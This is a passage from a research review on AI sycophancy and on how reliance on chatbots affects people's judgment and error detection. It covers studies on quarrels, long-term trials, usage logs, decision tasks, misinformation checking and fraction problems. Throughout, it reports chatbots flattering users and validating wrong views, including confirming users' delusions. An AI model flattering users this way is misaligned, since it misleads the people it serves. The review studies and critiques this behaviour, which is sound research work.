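Rates in real conversations can be much lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, and the overall rate rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. These figures aren't comparable with the 51% above, because most people asking for guidance haven't already had a vote go against their behavior. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, in a test where it continued conversations in which older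 models had been sycophantic.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues next ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four quarrels from the forum. Readers there had blamed the writer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third experiment, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did, so it was more realistic than the debugging study's tutor, which never disagreed.

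Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the affirming reply than with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
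| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because people knew more about those quarrels and had already made up their minds. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a letter to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of the letters written after the chatbot disapproved of the participant's behavior and in 50% of those written after it affirmed it.

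Neither a reply's tone nor its supposed author changed its effect on these judgments, though people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. A label warning that the chatbot "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced trust in it, but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

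### Affirmation compared with disapproval

The comparison chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments told people they had behaved badly, so it was not a neutral comparison. Suppose people rate themselves 5 out of 7 on average for being in the right after affirmation, and 4 after criticism. The whole difference would be due to affirmation if people who had spoken to no one averaged 4, and to criticism if they averaged 5. The experiments had no such group, so they can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism.

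Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as implicit approval. This is a problem for any study that uses a neutral assistant as its baseline, because some users may think the assistant agrees with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Criticism may therefore explain a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. But blaming the other person is not quite the opposite of blaming oneself, so both results could hold even if affirmation makes people feel more in the right.

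### Why a quarrel is only partly a test of error detection

Recognizing that one behaved badly is a form of error detection, and the forum's vote gives a rough answer key for the imagined quarrels. But the vote went against the writer in all four, so the experiments could measure something like a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate, and can't separate a fall in sensitivity from a shift in criterion. The simplest explanation is that the reply persuaded participants about that one quarrel.

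The live chats had no correct answers against which to check participants' judgments. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint of the same paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels so that people's beliefs could shift. Some participants were presumably in the right, and becoming more convinced of it would have made their beliefs more accurate. Willingness to repair is even harder to score, because people sometimes apologize to keep the peace when they have done nothing wrong.

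Participants also judged only the quarrel they had just read about or discussed, so these experiments, like those with the number puzzle and the faulty programs, did not measure how well people did on new cases without help.

### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial ran longer and included the missing comparison groups. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. A trial of error detection could reuse this four-group design. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, about one every other day, and chose from 16 topics. Most topics involved an unwise act, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical approval could do some harm. The group without a chatbot only filled in surveys at the start and end.

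All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree with users even without instructions to do so. For the neutral version, a language model therefore edited each reply to remove any validating language. This made the neutral chatbot less affirming than ordinary GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't show how three weeks with the ordinary model would have compared.

The table gives the main differences between the affirming and neutral groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It resembles d′, but it compares groups of people and doesn't measure how well anyone separates errors from sound work.

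| Outcome, affirming compared with neutral | Size of difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap between seeking advice from the AI and from friends and family | 0.19 | .034 |
| Lower satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 | .022 |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 | .719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 | .295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | .861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | .263 |

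The first two differences are statistically significant but small. A d of 0.19 means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the affirming group would have the smaller advice-seeking gap about 55% of the time. The groups differed by 0.37 points on the 7-point scale. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

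These results matter for error detection because friends and relatives also catch mistakes. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the affirming chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand it (d = 0.18). Someone who feels this way might miss an error because she never asked for a second opinion, even if her own ability to spot errors was unchanged. The trial didn't show that people asked for fewer opinions.

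### What the null results mean

If months of agreement gradually distort people's judgment, some sign of it might appear within three weeks. Certainty is the clearest place to look, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured it after every conversation. It stayed flat or fell slightly. People with the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted.

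The trial also probably rules out anything more than a small effect on intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they could be wrong. It had around 340 people in each group, which gives a margin of error on d of about 0.15 in either direction. But people rated their own humility, and the manager with the December price cut could sincerely say that she welcomes correction and still not notice that December distorts her sales figures.

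*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior in the same trial, using 95,405 messages. It counted requests for the chatbot to supply a judgment, an interpretation, a decision or a personal message, rather than help the user work one out. These made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The groups did not differ in how this share changed over time. Since the challenging chatbot had the same effect as the affirming one, agreement can't be the only cause. People may make more of these requests when a chatbot expresses opinions.

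The trial is therefore evidence against a rapid, general rise in certainty or fall in humility. It is much weaker evidence about error detection, because nobody had to find an error and the topics had no verified answers. If a person's certainty stayed at 80% while her accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the trial would have recorded no change. Three weeks may also be too short for the effects of lost practice to show.

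### Why people choose the affirming version

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, before choosing one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, so the choices reflect first impressions.

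In the quarrel experiments, participants also rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the source of those replies. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite pattern of demand in their experiment, so the preference may depend on what people ask about.

If people do choose their assistants this way, comparing everyday users of agreeable and less agreeable assistants would be misleading. People who dislike being corrected might pick the agreeable one, and they might already have been worse at finding their own errors. Randomly assigning people to assistants avoids this problem.

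### What usage logs can and cannot show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt values that are not their own or act against their values. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, including cases where Claude confirmed a user's delusions. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought.

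The milder cases may matter more for error detection. The mild category for false beliefs covers sycophancy and failure to challenge minor factual errors, which is closer to approving a flawed pricing plan. It appeared in about 1 in 60 conversations. That figure may miss relevant cases because Sharma and colleagues first screened out purely technical conversations. A conversation in which an assistant wrongly approved a faulty program might never have reached the classifier.

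In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. For example, users may send fewer complaints about basic failures as models improve, so other conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

Judging by their ratings, users often do not notice the problem. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an assistant has left users better informed.

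None of this measures users' later ability. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by "outcomes, not capacities," so losing a skill doesn't always count, as with someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also analyzed each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user who received bad confirmation in March was worse at checking a plan in June.

*LLMs as Oracles* followed 52 people who donated their chat histories, letting the researchers' software classify 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of asking the assistant to supply the judgment, decision or wording rose by about 40% a year. They may have been getting less practice at judging such matters themselves, but nobody tested how well they could still do it.

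The donors also often misjudged how they used the assistant. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often, and they tended to underestimate how often they asked the assistant to decide for them. A study linking unaided test scores to months of assistant use would therefore do better to record that use than to ask people about it.

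## Thirty decisions in which agreeable advice still helped

Most studies so far compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical or unusually well-informed one. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared agreeable chatbots with no chatbot, across 30 kinds of decision. Their ordinary chatbot favored the user's side, yet it made people somewhat more accurate and brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This is the strongest evidence against the worry that affirming assistants distort judgment.

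### Stating a leaning before asking for advice

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions drawn at random from the 30. The tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick ones likely to give a striking result. Many, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, had no correct answer.

Seven of the thirty decisions had a correct answer. In one, a company's earnings had risen from $50,000 to $75,000, and participants had to forecast the next year's earnings. According to the instructions, the next change would be 20% of the last change plus 80% of a market trend of $5,000. That comes to $9,000, so the correct forecast is $84,000. Someone who assumed that earnings would grow by the same amount again would say $100,000.

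After reading a task, participants clicked a button to show which way they were leaning, for example toward a higher or a lower forecast. Then, at random, they either went straight to the decision, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant did three or four tasks under each condition. The conversations opened with a ready-made message stating the participant's leaning, and few people edited it, so the chatbot's input nearly always included that leaning.

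A language model measured the slant by checking each conversation against a list of 201 considerations, such as the fund's higher expected return or the risk of a bad year. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

### Closer decisions despite the slant

Without a chatbot, the decisions of people with opposite leanings differed by about 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by about a fifth, whereas the gap should have grown if people had taken slanted advice at face value.

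| Change compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between their beliefs about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on the seven tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the answer on those seven tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |

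One conversation shows how an agreeable chatbot can lead someone away from their initial preference. A participant who favored the savings account said that a 15% fall in the fund would be upsetting. The chatbot agreed that savings suited them, but suggested putting a small portion, perhaps a fifth, in the fund anyway. The participant invested $200 in the fund.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the reduction was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, the gap grew by a marginally significant amount. The average of 0.22 is partly inflated by three yes-or-no decisions, where even random changes of mind bring the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those decisions with ratings of certainty, the average fell to 0.13.

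Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Just before making these predictions, they had answered a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them think more about its harms.

People's decisions can converge without improving. Two people who move closer together on how much money to give a stranger have not corrected an error, because that choice has no correct answer. The seven tasks with correct answers matter more for error detection, and on those the ordinary chatbot provided a modest but real benefit.

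It is unclear whether the extra sycophancy reduced that benefit, but it did not make people more accurate than the ordinary chatbot did. The improvement with the more sycophantic chatbot was 0.10 in a simple comparison, but only 0.04 and no longer significant after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks. People's certainty rose at least as much with this chatbot as with the ordinary one. On the 23 tasks without a correct answer, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary chatbot.

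*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found little effect on outcomes. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four chatbots, whose instructions ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user. In the other, 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback. Neither how often people changed their opinions nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly between chatbots. But with only about 50 people per chatbot, either study could easily have missed a modest effect.

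### Discounting expected agreement

Why would slanted advice help? Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, so they discount its agreement and keep the information. Their model treats the chatbot as having an imperfect estimate of the right answer, s, which it shifts toward the user's leaning by an amount β:

message = s + β for a user who leans high, or s − β for a user who leans low

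The user subtracts the shift she expects, β̄, and averages the result with her own estimate. If w is the weight she gives the advice, the gap between a user who leans high and one who leans low changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap]

Suppose one user forecasts earnings of $100,000 and another forecasts $60,000, while the chatbot's own estimate is the correct $84,000. Both users give the advice and their own view equal weight, so w is ½. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars under different slants.

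| Actual slant | Slant the users expect | What the chatbot tells them | Their final forecasts | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 94 and 74 | 92 and 72 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 104 and 64 | 97 and 67 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 114 and 54 | 102 and 62 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 94 and 74 | 97 and 67 | 30 |

In the top row, the users expect exactly the slant they get. Both work out that the chatbot's estimate is 84, and both end up closer to the truth. They benefit less if the slant is larger than they expect, or if they don't expect one at all. Advice pushes the users further apart only when the unexpected part of the slant is more than half of their initial disagreement. The model can explain why the ordinary chatbot reduced disagreement while the more sycophantic one had almost no effect on it.

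### Where discounting should fail

The account implies that people should be vulnerable when a chatbot agrees much more than the ones they are used to, or when they have little experience of chatbots and take agreement at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for this. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among those who used it less.

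That difference has other possible explanations. Frequent users also rated the conversations as more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. The model also predicts that frequent users will have the same advantage with the more sycophantic chatbot, because inexperienced users would underestimate its slant by the same additional amount. But the gap narrowed by about 0.03 in both groups.

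Warning labels offer another test of the discounting account, because telling people that a chatbot tends to agree should make them discount its agreement more. The label tested by Ibrahim and colleagues did not reliably do this, which is some evidence against the account. But the label reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, so it may not have changed people's expectations enough to be a strong test.

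Discounting is also harder when a chatbot selects evidence, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, than when it shifts its estimate by a fairly predictable amount. The account is even less useful when an assistant's agreement contains no information. In the model, the chatbot's message still depends on the truth, so a user who subtracts the slant learns something, but the manager learns nothing from an assistant that approves all her pricing plans. If she knows this, she can ignore its approval and be no worse off than if she had not asked, but if she thinks its approval means something, she will become surer of her bad plans as well as her good ones.

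Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the 30 tasks gave people some reasons to reconsider, unlike the confirming chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more in conversations where it stated more facts. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people benefited from the information rather than the agreement.

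They add that agreement might do more harm where people's identities are at stake, as in politics. Their participants had little reason to defend a forecast about an imaginary company.

### Advice that was almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when the information is bad. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question, and some had access to advice from a language model that nearly always got these details wrong.

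The advice was wrong but not sycophantic. Participants had not told the model what they thought, so it could not agree with them. The experiments therefore test how people treat false information, not flattery.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also recorded whether answers were correct. The approximate results below are averages over the people in those three experiments who had no money at stake.

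| Share of all questions | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Wrong answers | about 45% | about 89% |
| Declined to answer | about 28% | about 1% |

The AI led some people to guess when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". It must also have led some to give up an answer they knew or could have worked out, because correct answers fell by about two thirds.

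One experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no AI and no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and people answered 28% of the questions correctly, so the two roughly matched. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell to 10%.

### What money changed

In the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so answering made sense only if the chance of being right was above 50%.

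The incentives made people more careful. In the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, people with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They answered 16% correctly instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%. But people without AI declined 41% when money was at stake. By these figures, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent.

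Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of incentives on whether people declined to answer. It did not in any of the three experiments. The last one displayed the advice automatically instead of only when people asked for it, and the results were much the same.

The advice was usually wrong, and the researchers argue that following it therefore cannot have been sensible delegation. But participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to mislead the model, and nobody told them which answers were right, so trusting an AI on a film question may have been a reasonable bet. Three leading models that the researchers tried were often correct on all but the hardest of the six questions. The experiments do not show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right.

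People also deferred to AI on logic and reasoning questions, not just film trivia. In experiments Shaw described to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, participants could consult ChatGPT on such questions. When the researchers had made the chatbot's answer wrong, participants who consulted it still adopted that answer more than 80% of the time.

### Good advice, bad advice and later ability

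The two sets of experiments are compatible. People can allow for flattery because they know it leans toward their own view, but they can't do the same for an invented fact because they don't know in which direction it is wrong. While an assistant is available, the quality of a decision therefore seems to depend more on how much true information the assistant's answers contain than on how agreeable they sound. Agreement still does harm if it replaces that information. In the 30 tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts than the ordinary one and gave the right answer less often.

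Neither study tested what people could do afterwards. Someone who copied $84,000 from the chatbot would count as accurate even if she did not understand how to combine the two trends, and she might get the next forecast wrong. Someone else might have learned the method from the conversation and do better on the next one.

The design of the 30-task experiment would also make a lasting effect hard to see. Participants switched between tasks with and without a chatbot, and their decisions without one formed part of the baseline. If the conversations had changed how participants reasoned alone, later baseline decisions would have changed too, hiding some of the effect.

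Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of financial incentives that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to withhold an answer. This is plausible for people who had used the advice for a few minutes. But the incentives restored only a small part of that willingness, and nobody in the AI groups answered new questions after losing access. The conclusion may not hold for someone who has relied on an assistant for months and has had little practice noticing when she doesn't know.

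## A month of checking news with a chatbot

Spotting fake news is a form of error detection with known right answers, and researchers can test it repeatedly with new items. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 American and British adults over a month. It is the closest existing measurement of what happens to unaided error detection as people keep using a chatbot. People judged news much more accurately with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items on their own just after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower at the end of the month than at the start. Affirmation can't explain the fall, because this chatbot corrected people's mistakes.

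### What happened in each session

The participants completed three online sessions of about 40 minutes, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. They first judged whether each of four news items was real or fake. Each item was a picture with a caption, and two of the four were fake. They then discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

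The items came from a dataset that Huang, Dugan and colleagues built from New York Times photographs and captions (*MiRAGeNews*, 2024). To make each fake, they had GPT-4 turn a real caption into a misleading one that kept the same names, then had an image generator illustrate it. Three students on a graduate course judged each item, and their majority vote caught only 60.3% of the generated pictures and 53.5% of the generated captions.

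The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched the web for each caption and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. One participant thought a picture of voters in Kyrgyzstan was fake because it showed soldiers. The chatbot replied that credible outlets had reported the vote and that soldiers often guard polling stations, and the participant switched to "real" with complete confidence. When people were already right, the chatbot supported them. Someone who was 50% sure that a picture of reassembled aircraft wreckage was real became 100% sure after the chatbot confirmed it.

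Rani and colleagues removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot misclassified them, so it was highly accurate on the rest. After talking to it, people corrected about 81% of their wrong first judgments and kept almost 99% of their right ones. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points, from roughly 73% to 94%.

### Testing minutes or weeks after the last conversation

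Each session included an unaided test before the conversations and another after them. The table shows how accuracy on each test changed between week 0 and week 4. The interval in the second row is an estimate from the paper's test statistic.

| Unaided test | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot that day | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| Just after using the chatbot | −15.3 | about −24 to −7 |

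The test before the conversations is the better sign of lasting loss. In weeks 2 and 4 it was a delayed test, taken two weeks after people had last used the study's chatbot, and tiredness from that day's conversations could not affect it. Its baseline is also cleaner, because in week 0 people took it before they had ever used the study's chatbot, whereas they took the other test after four conversations. The 15-point fall is relative to the end of the first session, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as relative to before the study started.

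On this better measure, the result is inconclusive. The 6.8-point fall could be due to chance, but the interval also includes a loss as large as the headline figure. The experiment also doesn't establish that the two falls differ, because the 8.5-point gap between them has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

If the two falls do differ, people may have checked less carefully when they had just been using the chatbot. Lost practice is a less plausible explanation. Over the month, each person discussed only 12 news items with the chatbot, too few to displace much of their ordinary news reading. They also judged each item alone first and then heard evidence about whether they were right, so the sessions gave them extra practice with feedback.

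### Fewer hits with steady false alarms

The fall in accuracy just after chatbot use came almost entirely from the fakes. Accuracy on fakes fell by 12.9 points per two-week step, while accuracy on real items fell by a statistically insignificant 1.5. If flagging a fake counts as a hit and flagging a real item as a false alarm, the hit rate fell by about 26 points over the month and the false-alarm rate rose by about 3. Some studies, including *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), instead count accepting a true item as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

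Calculating d′ also requires the starting rates, but Rani and colleagues describe the changes for fake and real items as slopes. The table therefore applies those slopes to three possible starting points. The last column shows what the week 4 false-alarm rate would have been if a change in criterion alone had caused the same fall in hits.

| Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | False alarms if only the criterion moved |
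|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% → 49% | 25% → 28% | 1.35 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.30 | 9% |
| 85% → 59% | 15% → 18% | 2.07 → 1.15 | 0 → 0.34 | 3% |
| 60% → 34% | 10% → 13% | 1.53 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.77 | 3% |

In all three cases, d′ falls by 0.8 or 0.9. If only the criterion had shifted, false alarms would have fallen too, as in the example of the manager's pricing plans, and accuracy on real items in the first row would have risen by 16 points. The margin of error on the paper's slope allows a rise of about 9 points at most. This rules out a pure criterion shift in the first two rows, but not in the third, where false alarms were already too rare to fall much further. A loss of sensitivity is therefore more likely, but not certain. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the actual rates.

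People seem to have kept roughly the same threshold for objecting, while the fakes gave them a weaker impression of being wrong. c can rise without a change in the threshold because it measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the average fake and the average real item. When fakes start to look more like real news, that midpoint moves toward the real items, and c rises by half the fall in d′ if the threshold stays the same. In the first row, half the fall in d′ is 0.39, which is more than the whole rise in c, so the rise doesn't show that people became more reluctant to object.

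Lost ability, less effort or harder cases (here, better fakes in week 4) could each explain the low unaided score, and d′ can't distinguish between them.

### Rival explanations

Differences between the fakes are a plausible explanation. Rani and colleagues spread 49 items over the three sessions, about 16 per session, of which perhaps eight were fake. Replacing two fakes that 90% of people catch with two that only 30% catch would lower the hit rate across those eight by 15 points. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items, so its p-value (below .001) doesn't account for chance differences in which fakes appeared in which session.

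Rotating the items would have dealt with this. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers tested analysts on two sets of pictures, one before training and one after. Some analysts saw set A first and others set B, so any difference in difficulty between the sets canceled out. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, with no significant change in criterion.

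Participants may also have grown tired or bored. People can get worse at detecting fakes over a long run of items, as in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 60.9% under sustained exposure. Tiredness within a session would lower the final test score every time, so it can't by itself explain why scores fell from one session to the next, but declining interest in the study could. Participants received $8 per session and a $3 bonus for completing all three, which gave them a reason to return but little reason to examine the last pictures carefully.

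Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group judging the same items on the same schedule without a chatbot. Such a group would show how much accuracy falls anyway. Their code repository, *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, lists an analysis comparing two conditions, but the paper reports results only for the persuasive chatbot.

Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. Every comparison involves the same remaining 67 people, so dropout could not have caused the decline in scores by changing who took the test. But the people who left might have responded differently to the chatbot, so the average effect among everyone recruited could be larger or smaller.

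Each test was also very short, with only two fakes, so a person's hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* also used only two false items per person and warns that its signal detection results are only approximate. Averaging over 67 people still gives a usable estimate for the group.

The number of ratings is also unclear. The paper reports 4,536, but 67 people judging four items at three points in each of three sessions would have produced only 2,412. The test comparing ratings made just after chatbot use in weeks 0 and 4 seems to have used about 660, or roughly ten per person.

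### What the chatbot taught

The chatbot's main advantage was that it could search the web. When the researchers tested it without search on a small set of items, it classified only 42.8% correctly from the pictures. During the experiment, it often told people that credible outlets had or hadn't reported an event. In the unaided tests, participants had only the picture and caption, so they could not check for such reports. By week 4, one participant said the chatbot had taught them to cross-check sources, a useful habit they had no way to show in those tests.

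The chatbot gave much less instruction in judging the picture itself. It asked about visible flaws, such as inconsistent lighting, in only 22.9% of conversations. In one conversation, a participant correctly said that a caption about the World Economic Forum was fake. The chatbot defended the Forum and answered questions about its history and leadership, but never pointed out any sign that the item was fake. The participant's confidence still rose from 60 to 75.

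About a quarter of participants wrote comments suggesting growing confidence in what the chatbot was teaching them. MIT News contrasts this with their falling performance, but the decline is an average over all 67 participants, not just that quarter. Rani and colleagues classed another fifth as coming to depend on the chatbot. These categories are rather loose, since the paper uses the same comment, from a participant who described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, to illustrate both growing dependence and growing skepticism.

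The conversation transcripts don't clearly show dependence either. People's agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month, according to a count of keywords. But the keywords included "okay", "yes" and "i see", which someone might also type to get through a conversation quickly.

The researchers suggest that chatbots should ask questions instead of giving answers. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). However, guiding questions correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with people's accuracy before that day's conversations. The questions may have helped people improve from one session to the next, as the researchers suggest, or people who were already good at spotting fakes may have given answers that prompted such questions. The 0.29 correlation was only just significant and was one of dozens the researchers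 examined, so the proposal needs a randomized test.

### Agreement that people had earned

The experiment tests dependence on a persuasive and accurate aid. When the participant doubted the picture from Kyrgyzstan, the chatbot argued against the mistake, whereas an affirming assistant would have agreed that the soldiers looked suspicious. People therefore had good reason to trust the chatbot, and its agreement was some evidence that they were right.

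They still heard a lot of agreement. Their first judgments were right about 73% of the time, so support from the chatbot was warranted in roughly nine of their 12 conversations. An affirming assistant would have supported them in the other three as well. If Rani and colleagues had given one to a second group, the two groups' experiences would have differed mainly in those three conversations, and such a small difference would have made any effect on later judgment hard to detect.

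## Students and programmers tested after the assistant is removed

Unlike the news study, removal studies have a comparison group. Some people use an assistant while others work without one, and then everyone answers the same questions without it. The assisted groups have had help for anywhere from ten minutes to more than two years, and they have usually scored lower than the comparison group. Most of these people were learning or practicing something, so they may have improved less than the others rather than lost an ability.

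### Ten minutes of help with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly selected group had a chatbot for the first 12 problems. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

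People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group, who had worked alone throughout. But the two groups were no longer comparable by then, because the control group had lost its weakest members and the chatbot group had kept most of its own. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, and people with the chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group.

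Dropping 43 people from the control group could alone explain most of the gap. If they would have solved 10% of the last three problems, including them would lower the group's score from 74% to about 57%.

The second experiment, with 667 people, moved the check to before the help began. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers dropped those who got all three wrong. Together with the attention check, this removed 11.7% of the chatbot group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group had a side panel showing the solutions to the easy problems, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups had a similar interruption. A third experiment used much the same design with reading questions.

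| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with the earlier check | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in solved fraction problems shrank from 17 points to 6 with the better check but was still statistically significant. It was about the same (7 points) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was not significant. The evidence that AI help makes people give up therefore comes mainly from the small reading experiment, because the first fraction experiment had the selection problem and the largest of the three experiments did not clearly confirm this effect.

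Extra skipping would account for only about half of each gap, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers to problems they attempted.

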